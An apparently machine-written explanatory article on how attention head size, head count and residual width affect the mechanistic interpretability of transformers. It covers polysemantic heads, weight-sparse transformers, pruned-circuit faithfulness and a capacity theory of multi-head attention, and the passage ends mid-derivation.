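# How attention head size affects the interpretability of transformer models

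## What head size, head count and residual width determine

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The network represents each token as a vector of numbers, which a stack of layers updates. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately. Attention layers move information from one token to another, so the vector at "it" can gain information about the noun that "it" stands for.

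An attention layer consists of attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes its own pattern of which earlier tokens to read and copies information from them. Model designers choose how many heads a layer has and how many dimensions each head gets, usually with accuracy and speed in mind. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, have often treated the head as a basic part. They find out what each head does, then explain the model's behaviour as heads working together. This works well when a head has one job but badly when it has several unrelated ones. Head size may affect how many unrelated jobs each head does, and so how easily people can read and check the model.

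### One attention layer, step by step

The vector of token $i$, written $x_i$, has $d_{model}$ entries, and this number is the residual width. The vector is called the residual stream because each layer reads it and adds to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers communicate.

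A head begins by multiplying each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights:

$$q_i = W_Q\,x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K\,x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V\,x_i$$

The results are the token's query, key and value. All three have length $d_{head}$, the head dimension, which is normally much smaller than $d_{model}$. The head then compares the query of the current token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ up to that point:

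$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ keeps attention scores on the same scale for any head dimension. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that if the entries of $q$ and $k$ are random numbers of order one, their dot product is a sum of $d_{head}$ terms with random signs, so its typical size is $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. Without the correction, a head with 256 dimensions would start with scores around 16, and a head with 16 dimensions would start with scores around 4. The wide head would then put nearly all its attention on a single token before any training.

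A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head uses them to average the values, and a fourth matrix carries the average back to the width of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O\,r_i$$

The layer adds the outputs $o_i$ of all its heads to $x_i$ and passes the sum to the next layer. Textbooks often describe this step as joining the vectors $r_i$ of all the heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation, since one can split the large matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's $r_i$ by its block, and add the results. The additive form is useful for interpretability because it makes each head's contribution a separate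 term, which a researcher can inspect or delete.

Having more than one attention head is convenient because separate heads can use separate queries and keys for different relations. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the example of "Franklin", which could mean Rosalind Franklin, making an earlier mention of DNA relevant, or Benjamin Franklin, making an earlier mention of a kite relevant. Training determines which head handles which relations, and the resulting division isn't guaranteed to be tidy.

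### Where a head attends and what it copies

The four matrices of a head only ever act in pairs. Put the definitions of $q$ and $k$ into the score, and those of $v$ and $r$ into the output, and (leaving out the square root) what remains is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top\,W_{QK}\,x_j \quad\text{with}\quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j \quad\text{with}\quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

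Elhage and colleagues named the two parts of an attention head the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from the tokens it attends to. Researchers can study each circuit separately. If they run an attention-only model once, save every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen, the output is a linear function of the input tokens.

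The separation between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors, as an example from the same work shows. In a model with a single attention layer, one head made "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK circuit sent attention from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raised the probability of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit depends only on the token being attended to, which was "keep" in both cases, so the head also made "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Two heads, one for each phrase, could have avoided the mistake. Sharing a head between two jobs can therefore make the model's predictions worse, in addition to any difficulty it creates for interpretation.

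### What changes when the same width is cut differently

Each of a head's four matrices holds $d_{head} \times d_{model}$ numbers. With $h$ heads, the layer therefore has

$$4 \cdot h \cdot d_{head} \cdot d_{model}$$

weights. Most designs set $h \cdot d_{head} = d_{model}$, and then the total is $4\,d_{model}^2$ however the designer splits the width ("about" that many, as some models add a few bias terms). Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, trace this convention to the original transformer paper of 2017. They also give a practical case: BERT-large, a Google language model with a residual width of 1,024, has 336 million parameters whether it has 8, 16 or 32 heads per layer.

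GPT-2 small, for example, has a residual width of 768, and each of its 12 layers has 12 heads of 64 dimensions. OpenAI could have divided the same 768 dimensions into 3 heads of 256 or 48 heads of 16.

| For one attention layer of width 768 | 3 heads of 256 | 12 heads of 64 | 48 heads of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in each head | 786,432 | 196,608 | 49,152 |
| Weights in the layer | 2,359,296 | 2,359,296 | 2,359,296 |
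| Head count × head dimension | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| Separate attention patterns | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Largest possible rank of each head's $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ | 256 | 64 | 16 |

The last row needs some explanation. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can respond to. On paper $W_{QK}$ is a large matrix, 768 by 768, but everything in it has to pass through query and key vectors that are only $d_{head}$ long. One can write the score out as

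$$x_i^\top\,W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{m=1}^{d_{head}} (a_m \cdot x_i)(b_m \cdot x_j)$$

where $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the $m$-th rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Each term multiplies one property of the current token by one property of the earlier token. A head of 16 dimensions has 16 such terms with which to settle where it attends, and a head of 256 has 256. The same cap holds on the OV side. A head of 64 dimensions copies from at most 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, ignores the other 704, and writes its result into at most 64. Two heads can thus easily work in the same layer without touching the same dimensions. (Whether a low cap stops a head from doing useful work is a matter of dispute.)

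Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, measures a layer's resources for deciding where to attend by its total key dimension, $D_K = h \cdot d_k$, where $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys in one head. All three splits in the table have a $D_K$ of 768.

It may seem odd that the split matters at all, given that the weights could be number for number the same. Suppose one took the 12 heads of GPT-2 small and added up their raw scores before the softmax. The sum

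$$q^{1}_i \cdot k^{1}_j + q^{2}_i \cdot k^{2}_j + \dots + q^{12}_i \cdot k^{12}_j$$

is exactly the dot product of one long query with one long key, so the 12 heads would have become a single head of 768 dimensions. Adler makes the general point that heads whose scores simply add up are equivalent to one head. They stay distinct because each applies its own softmax to its own scores. Head count is therefore the number of separate attention patterns a layer can form, and head dimension is the number of terms that go into each of them.

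Many newer models, including Llama 3, depart from the convention by sharing one set of keys and values among several heads, which saves memory and brings the parameter count below $4\,d_{model}^2$. Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose setting head size independently of residual width, in which case each added head adds weights. If an experiment changes the head dimension and lets $h \cdot d_{head}$ change too, it changes both the total width of the heads and how that width is divided among them, and either could cause a difference in the result.

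Residual width determines how much space the layers share for passing information to one another. According to Elhage and colleagues, it ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, while heads often have 64 or 128 dimensions in both. Larger models have therefore mostly added more heads rather than wider ones, and GPT-3, for example, has 96 in each layer.

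### More features than dimensions

Explaining what it means for one head to do several jobs requires an account of how a network stores several things in one vector. Networks are usually thought to store features, which are directions in the model's activations that each stand for one recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French. If features with directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are present with strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the vector is the sum $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$. The dot product of this vector with a feature's direction gives that feature's strength, and does so perfectly if the directions are at right angles to each other. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, and a language model may benefit from representing far more properties than that.

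In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, a network represented only the two most important ones, in directions at right angles. It represented more features when they were rare, but in overlapping directions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the error caused by the overlap is called interference.

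An example with three features in a plane shows how this works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents them as directions of length one, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The table gives the readings when features of strength 1 are present, first raw and then after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Features present | Raw readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
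|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Three features share two dimensions, yet when only one is present it is recovered exactly. When two are present, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and no method of reading can distinguish the result from an empty vector. Whether representing the third feature is worth these errors depends on how often features occur together. If each is present on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about three tokens in 10,000. A network that can tolerate errors at that rate can represent a third feature without a third dimension.

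There is also a floor under the overlap, however one arranges the directions. For $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, some pair must have a dot product, ignoring its sign, of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m\,(d-1)}}$$

a result known as the Welch bound. For three directions in two dimensions it gives ½, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best available. Apply it to 1,000 features and the floor is about 0.05 in 256 dimensions, 0.12 in 64 and 0.25 in 16. Queries and keys are vectors of just these lengths. A narrow head would thus suffer more interference than a wide one if it had to tell the same 1,000 features apart. But a layer with narrow heads has more of them, and each might have fewer features to deal with. A good deal of the disagreement over head size comes down to which of these effects wins, and in which kind of task.

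### Heads with several jobs

A head is polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs and monosemantic if it does one recognisable job. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a clear case in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The head has three behaviours:

- It joins up years. The model receives 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
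- It joins up long words that arrive in pieces, attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends from a line break to an earlier line break, which helps the model keep track of how wide the lines of a text are.

The definition depends on the word "unrelated", which isn't always easy to apply. Luger and colleagues also examined a head that picks out the right answer in multiple-choice questions. It was active in sentiment classification and dialogue too, with quite different features each time. Yet in every case it seemed to find the content that the model was about to repeat. Their best guess is that the head does one general job, though they are not fully convinced.

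Polysemanticity does not require superposition. The output of a single neuron in an MLP layer is a multiple of one fixed direction, so if the neuron has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell which one applies. A head can write into as many directions as it has dimensions. Luger and colleagues explain that it can therefore put unrelated results into distinguishable directions, which later layers can tell apart using only that head's output. A wide head may perform several functions simply because it has enough dimensions to do so, which is one reason to suspect that head dimension matters for interpretability.

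Polysemantic heads, which have several unrelated roles, seem to be common. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that they make up at least 90 percent of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and examined by hand the ten features most closely tied to each head. Ten features can reveal that a head has unrelated roles, but they can also miss some of its roles, so if the estimate is wrong, it is more likely too low than too high.

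This is a practical problem for auditors, who have to establish what a model does before others rely on it. One way to investigate a head is to watch where it attends on sample text, but samples from a single task tend to show only a single job. The Haiku head had earlier been identified as a "line width" head in an investigation of how the model breaks lines. Luger and colleagues found its jobs involving years and split words only when they looked at a broad range of text. By feeding in one year after another, they also found that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor their breakdown into features had revealed.

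The other way is to remove the head, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and see what gets worse. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) treats this as stronger evidence than observation because it tests cause and effect. But removing a polysemantic head disrupts several functions at once, so the auditor learns that the head matters but not what it matters for. Suppressing heads to repair a model's behavior is difficult for the same reason. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who suppressed 32 heads associated with toxic language and cut toxic output by 34 to 51 percent. If any of those heads also had other functions, suppressing them impaired those functions too.

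Researchers hold roughly three views on head size. Some think narrow heads are easier to interpret, because a head with few dimensions can perform few functions. Others think heads must be wide enough, because some attention operations need many dimensions and a narrower head would perform them badly or not at all. Still others think the head is the wrong unit to interpret at any width, because, as *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes, a model may spread one function over several heads (attention superposition) and may also put several functions in one head.

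## The view that narrow heads are easier to read

The case for narrow heads is that a head with 16 dimensions has less room for several unrelated jobs than one with 64 or 128. A layer of the same total width also has more heads if they are narrow, so two jobs are less likely to have to share one, as they did in the "keep in bay" example. Finally, a narrow head has fewer channels (entries in its query, key or value vectors) to examine.

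The main example of a model built with narrow heads comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero, in the hope that people could then read the algorithms inside. Most of their models have 8 layers, a residual width of 2,048 and heads of 16 dimensions. If the head dimensions in each layer add up to the residual width, as is usual, each layer has 128 heads. The paper mentions head 125 and channel 12 within it, which is consistent with these numbers. At the same width, a model with the more common 64-dimensional heads would have only 32 per layer.

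In an appendix, the authors say they use small heads, "which we find anecdotally to improve monosemanticity of attention heads", even though such heads run slowly on current hardware. Their observation deserves some weight because they analyzed individual heads by hand and spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they explained. But it is still anecdotal, and their models differ from ordinary ones in several other ways that could make the heads more monosemantic.

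### Training with almost every weight at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every weight is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream, so nothing discourages the model from spreading one concept over hundreds of entries and storing other concepts in the same ones. Gao and colleagues wanted to discourage this spreading. If a neuron has only a handful of connections, the model can't devote many of them to one concept.

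Training uses a standard optimiser, but after every step only the largest weights in each matrix are kept and the rest are set to zero. The model starts out dense, and the number of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of training. By the end, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A 16-dimensional head at width 2,048 has 131,072 weights, so at that rate an average head has at most a few hundred nonzero weights.

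The activations are sparse too, though much less so. At several points in each layer, the model keeps only the quarter of the entries with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. It does this separately for queries, keys and values. In a layer with 128 heads of 16 dimensions, this leaves an average of four active entries in each head's query, key and value vectors.

Gao and colleagues trained all the models on 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code. They also gave the models a lookup table that adjusts the prediction based only on the current token. Without it, the few remaining weights would have had to memorise which tokens commonly follow which.

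### Cutting a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to test whether sparse models are easier to read. In each task, the model must choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. One task is to choose a single or double quote to close a string. Another is to choose between `.add` and `+=`, which requires tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performs it. A circuit here is the subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour, which is a broader meaning than in the QK and OV circuits of a single head. Each part, or node, is a single neuron, a single channel of a query, key or value, or a single entry of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. They use the number of edges as the main measure of how easy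 the circuit is to read.

The search works by pruning. Every node gets a switch, and a node whose switch is off is frozen at its average value over the training data. An optimiser then sets the switches so as to make

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of nodes switched on})$$

as small as possible, where $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a node. (A switch that is either on or off gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve.) Gao and colleagues usually asked for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent on the right answer.

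The sparse models needed circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since freezing only the nodes in a circuit made performance on the task collapse.

When the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero makes the circuits smaller, and so easier to read, but makes the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both circuit size and prediction, because each neuron then has fewer connections and the model has more choice about where to put them. These results apply to readability as measured by circuit size. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the nodes' activations with on-off values, which would be easier to explain, but this generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights.

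### How one head closes a string

The quote task produced the paper's simplest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far contains an opening parenthesis and a double quote, followed by some text. The model has to end the string with a double quote, and it does so in three steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two signals at the opening quote. One is a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quote. The other is a quote type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
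2. A head in layer 10 takes the quote detector as its key and the type classifier as its value.
3. At the last token of the string the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies the classifier's value from it, and the sign of that value decides the closing quote.

In this circuit only one term of the attention score remains:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{c\,k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j \approx v_{\text{quote}}$$

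where $c$ is the constant query and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are single numbers. To take invented figures, let the opening quote score 6 and fifty other tokens score 0. After the softmax the quote gets $e^6/(e^6+50)$, or 89 percent, of the attention. If the classifier reads $+1$ for a double quote and $-1$ for a single one, and 0 elsewhere, the head delivers $+0.89$ or $-0.89$.

The authors tested the simplification that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training data. This raised the model's loss by about a sixth as much as removing the query altogether, so the query varies only a little.

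Gao and colleagues found a clean path through this exceptionally readable head, but they did not show that the head has a single function. The circuit uses only one of the head's QK channels and one of its value channels. The two neurons and two channels in the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and closing strings uses only 9 of them. When Gao and colleagues examined the same nodes across the whole training distribution, they found that some had exactly one meaning and others did not.

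Head width could still matter here. A head sums the terms from all its QK channels into one score before the softmax, so a channel that serves a different function could pull attention away from the opening quote. Each channel has 15 others that could interfere with it in a 16-dimensional head, and 63 in a 64-dimensional head. This may explain the authors' impression that small heads are cleaner.

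However, the head that closes strings may have had fewer than 16 dimensions. According to *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, OpenAI's notes accompanying the released models, this circuit comes from an older model of 118 million weights, trained somewhat differently from the published method. The head is number 82 in its layer. In a model of ordinary proportions, eleven layers with 83 heads of 16 dimensions would take over 200 million weights, so the heads were probably narrower than that.

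The larger released model, with 475 million weights, supplied a circuit for counting brackets. Its job is to decide whether a Python list should close with one bracket or two. Head 125 in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so every token gets about the same score and the head simply averages over the text. One of its value channels is active at each opening bracket. The result is roughly

$$r_i \approx \frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

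and head 80 in layer 4 turns this number into a yes or no. It does so by comparing the number against an attention sink, a learned option that lets a head put its attention on nothing in particular.

If that is the mechanism, a long list should cause errors, because the same number of brackets gives a smaller average when there are more tokens. Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model, before any pruning, and long nested lists did make it close with one bracket where it needed two. Placing an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list could cause the opposite mistake. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This kind of prediction is better evidence than a small circuit diagram, since the researchers derived an unexpected failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model.

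### What the head-size sweep measured

Gao and colleagues trained models of width 256, 512 and 1,024 with heads of 16, 32 and 64 dimensions, at a range of learning rates. They compared the models' loss, which measures how well each model predicts the next token, but not circuit size or the number of jobs per head. The comparison can therefore help to show how much small heads reduce accuracy, but it doesn't test whether they are easier to read, a claim the researchers support only anecdotally.

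The 16-fold reduction in circuit size also can't be attributed to head size, even in part. That figure compares sparse models with dense ones. If the dense models also had 16-dimensional heads, head size explains none of the difference. If their heads were wider, the comparison can't separate the effect of head size from that of sparsity.

Sparsity can make a model much easier to read without any change to how attention is divided. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces language models that limit how many neurons in each MLP layer may be active at once. The main model's neurons scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability measure, and the model supported compact circuits that people could read. The result concerns neurons rather than heads, so it does not show that sparsity would make a wide head easier to read.

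Even within the OpenAI models, other settings affected how clean attention looked. Gao and colleagues report that attention sinks led to cleaner attention circuits. In earlier experiments, activity within the heads became sparser when they gave the model explicit information about each token's position. They also found that a moderate limit on activations helped, while a strict one made the trade-off with capability worse, and that sparse weights make the residual stream's activations sparser even without a limit. Because so many factors affect the same outcome, an informal impression of one factor's effect can easily be wrong.

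The advice may also be hard to apply to ordinary dense models. In a sparse model, a head of 16 dimensions has too few connections to do much, and its channels mostly line up with recognisable signals. A dense head of the same size can use all 131,072 of its weights and store several jobs in overlapping directions. Small heads might help in sparse models but do little in dense ones. The reverse is also possible, because extreme weight sparsity may already have removed most of the mixing that narrow heads would otherwise prevent.

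### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication using models trained on simple children's stories instead of Python. The models had to match a pronoun to a name, work out which of two people a pronoun should refer to, and decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The main result mostly replicated. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on both pronoun tasks, but on the question-mark task only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

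The replication also found reasons to distrust them. Pruning searches for any set of nodes that gets the answer right, and that set need not work in the way the full model does. Four findings suggest that this happens:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher changed the correct answers so that a male name called for "is" and a female name for "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10, so the nonsense was harder to fit, but not by much.
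- **A missing attention pattern.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the person's name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes at all, so the head attended to every token equally. It got away with this because its remaining value channels were active almost only on names.
- **Nodes that change meaning.** One node was active on male names in the full model and, with the opposite sign, on female names after pruning. Another detected questions only in the pruned version.
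- **Failure on new cases.** Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these properly, by finding the gender of the person the pronoun refers to, or by a trick, taking the opposite gender of the other person. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose the right pronoun 81 percent of the time. Many of the pruned circuits were nearly always wrong, so they had learned the trick.

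The missing attention pattern is the omission most relevant to head size. Someone who saw only that pruned circuit would conclude that the head averages over the sentence, but in the full model it picks out a name. A head can therefore look simpler in a pruned circuit than it is, so counting functions per head from pruned circuits would give too low a number.

One difference from the original weakens the replication's criticism. The replication set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, because that gave smaller circuits. Its author thought in hindsight that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The author also blamed the pruning method and stressed that the results were little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

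In the discussion under the post, a researcher who works on decomposing weights reported the same problem with other kinds of circuit. In a large network one can nearly always find nodes that matter but cancel each other out, and removing them together leaves a small circuit that gives the right output. The proposed remedy was to remove many random or adversarial selections of the supposedly irrelevant nodes and require the circuit to give the right output every time.

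Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces a node's value with its value on another input that should mean the same thing, then checks that behaviour stays the same. They defend a weaker test, freezing a node at its average, by pointing out that deleting the circuit cripples the model. This shows that the nodes matter, but not whether they play the same role before and after pruning. The successful predictions about long lists are stronger support, but they cover only one circuit.

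### Explaining one weight at a time

One way to avoid the problem is to skip pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) took intact models, set a single weight to zero, and recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed. This method also isn't limited to chosen tasks. If a weight serves several unrelated purposes, zeroing it will change predictions in several unrelated places, and no short description will cover them all.

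A language model looked at the places where the weight mattered most and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each in the form of a small Python function that returns true or false for any token. To score a description $f$, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true, and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}$$

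$CE_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $CE_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed, and $CE_f$ the loss with the weight present only where the description $f$ holds. A second test restores the weight only where $f$ is false, which should repair almost nothing. A description passes if it recovers at least 75 percent in the first test and no more than 25 percent in the second, and if it is true for at most half of all tokens. The last condition excludes the description "always", which would otherwise score perfectly for every weight.

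For example, one weight in the OpenAI model mattered when the current token was "import" or "from", and that description recovered all of the weight's effect. A neuron that seemed to respond to numbers in general had nine nonzero input weights, and the descriptions linked several of them separately to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed, first on the text the language model used to write the description, then on new text, and finally on a stricter test that averages over ten more samples. The stories models come from the February replication, and Pythia-70m is a small ordinary language model.

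| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse stories model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense stories model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract of the study, under the bolder title *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These figures match the middle column. Under the stricter test, the sparse figures fell by roughly half and the dense ones fell nearly to zero. So the gap between sparse and dense models is real, but even in the best case most nonzero weights have no short description that is reliably accurate.

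The percentages shifted by up to about 30 points when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a different language model to write the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The percentages may also be too low, because a Python function that looks at nearby tokens can't easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, and don't explain what it does.

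The study offers little direct support for the view that narrow heads are easier to read. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took the weights in the table from MLP layers, so the rates don't measure attention heads. The most useful comparison is between the two stories models, which share an architecture and differ in sparsity. Head size therefore can't explain why the sparse one was more readable.

### Cost and scale

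Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Most of the extra compute is due to the scattered zeros, which current chips handle inefficiently, and part is due to neurons that stop responding during training. Better methods could reduce the compute needed, but the researchers expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones. They think it unlikely that anyone will train a frontier model this way, and suggest that a more realistic goal is a set of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

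They also caution that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable remains unsolved. They picked the three circuits they explained by hand because these looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts still spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though less than in dense models. They suggest that much wider models might fix this, or that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a network. Either way, complex behaviour in a more capable model would produce very large circuits, perhaps too large for people to read without automated help.

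Since most models will stay dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model as a readable stand-in for a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", simple learned maps that translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Bridges match residual streams rather than individual heads, so a job that one narrow head does in the sparse model could be done in the dense model by a wide head that also does other things, or by several heads.

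## Why many narrow heads can store more relations

The OpenAI researchers who found 16-dimensional heads cleaner did not explain why they should be. One possible reason is that when a layer stores many relations between tokens, splitting it into more heads leaves fewer relations to interfere with one another inside each head. Adler developed this idea into a theory of how many relations one attention layer can store, and tested it on small trained layers. The theory and tests make a good case that narrow heads can store more, but it is much less certain that this makes the heads easier to interpret.

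### The task and the budget

Suppose a layer has to store the facts that Paris belongs with France and Rome with Italy. Adler's task has $m$ items and $m'$ such relations, each running from one item to another, and the weights have to store all of them. The layer receives a context, which is any selection of the items. For every possible context, it must link each item present to those of its partners that are also present. If the context contains Paris, Italy and France, the layer should link Paris to France, but if France is missing, it should link Paris to nothing.

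Most of the analysis concerns a simple case in which each item has exactly one partner and is the partner of exactly one item, so $m' = m$. No token in this case needs to attend to several places at once. That need is the usual explanation for multiple heads, so any benefit from extra heads here must have another cause.

The theory covers only the QK circuit, on the grounds that the OV circuit can't reliably repair a choice of the wrong token. In the main version, the layer compares every pair of items in every head, keeps the highest score, and counts the relation as present if that score passes a fixed threshold:

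$$\max_{a = 1,\dots,h} \; q^{a}_i \cdot k^{a}_j > \tau$$

The maximum is a simplified substitute for the softmax. It stops unrelated heads from adding noise to the score of the head that recognises a relation. Without a step like this, the heads would be equivalent to one wide head.

The question is how large the total key dimension $D_K$ must be, and how best to divide it.

### Why a wider residual stream needs less key budget

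Adler first proves a minimum for $D_K$ that holds for any number of heads. The argument works by counting. The query and key matrices together have $2\,d_{model}\,D_K$ weights. If each weight carries $b$ usable bits, the matrices have at most $2^{2b\,d_{model}D_K}$ different settings. Every set of relations needs a setting of its own, and there are $\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$ ways to choose $m'$ relations among $m$ items. Apart from a few bits for the threshold, this means

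$$2b\,d_{model}\,D_K \;\ge\; \log_2\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$$

and so the budget must be at least of order

$$\frac{m'}{d_{model}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

A second proof reaches the same result without counting bits. It assumes instead that weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the items) have bounded size and that the scores of present and absent relations differ by at least a fixed amount.

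There are about $2^{5340}$ possible sets of 512 relations among 512 items, so a layer needs about 5340 bits to store one. With a residual width of 64, each unit of $D_K$ adds 128 weights, 64 for queries and 64 for keys. At one usable bit per weight, the layer needs a $D_K$ of at least 42. With a residual width of 128, each unit adds twice as many weights, and the minimum falls to 21.

Doubling the residual width therefore halves the minimum key budget, and vice versa, so the total number of query and key weights stays the same. Similarly, in a separate theory of factual recall, Nichani, Lee and Bietti found that the number of facts a shallow transformer can store is close to proportional to its parameter count. In their task, a one-layer transformer can answer perfectly if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. A real network may therefore be able to use its MLP layers to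 store relations that don't fit into its attention layers.

### How interference builds up in one head

Adler constructs a working layer by hand and tracks the noise in it to work out which number of heads is best, since the counting argument doesn't show this.

In the simplest case, the residual stream has a separate dimension for every item. Each item gets a signature, a random string of $+1$s and $-1$s of length $d_k$. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is its partner's signature. When query and key match, every term of the dot product is $+1$ and the score is $d_k$. When they don't, the score is only about $\sqrt{d_k}$ in size, as for any random query and key. With 64 dimensions, a match scores 64 and a typical mismatch around 8 or $-8$. The largest mismatch score among all pairs is of order $\sqrt{d_k \log m}$, so a single head with width of order $\log m$ is enough to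 separate every match from every mismatch.

Items interfere with each other when they have to share dimensions. If 512 items have random vectors of length one in a stream of width 64, the dot product of any two typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or ⅛. A head identifies the current item by comparing its vector with those of all the items the head handles. The correct item gives 1, but each of the others gives about ⅛ or $-⅛$, so the resulting query is the correct signature plus or minus about ⅛ of every other signature stored in the head.

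These small amounts add up. For a head that serves $B$ items, the squared strength of the unwanted part is about $B/d_{model}$ times that of the correct signature. With all 512 items in one head, the ratio is 8. With 64 items it is 1. Keys suffer from the same leakage, and the dominant noise arises where the unwanted part of a query meets the unwanted part of a key:

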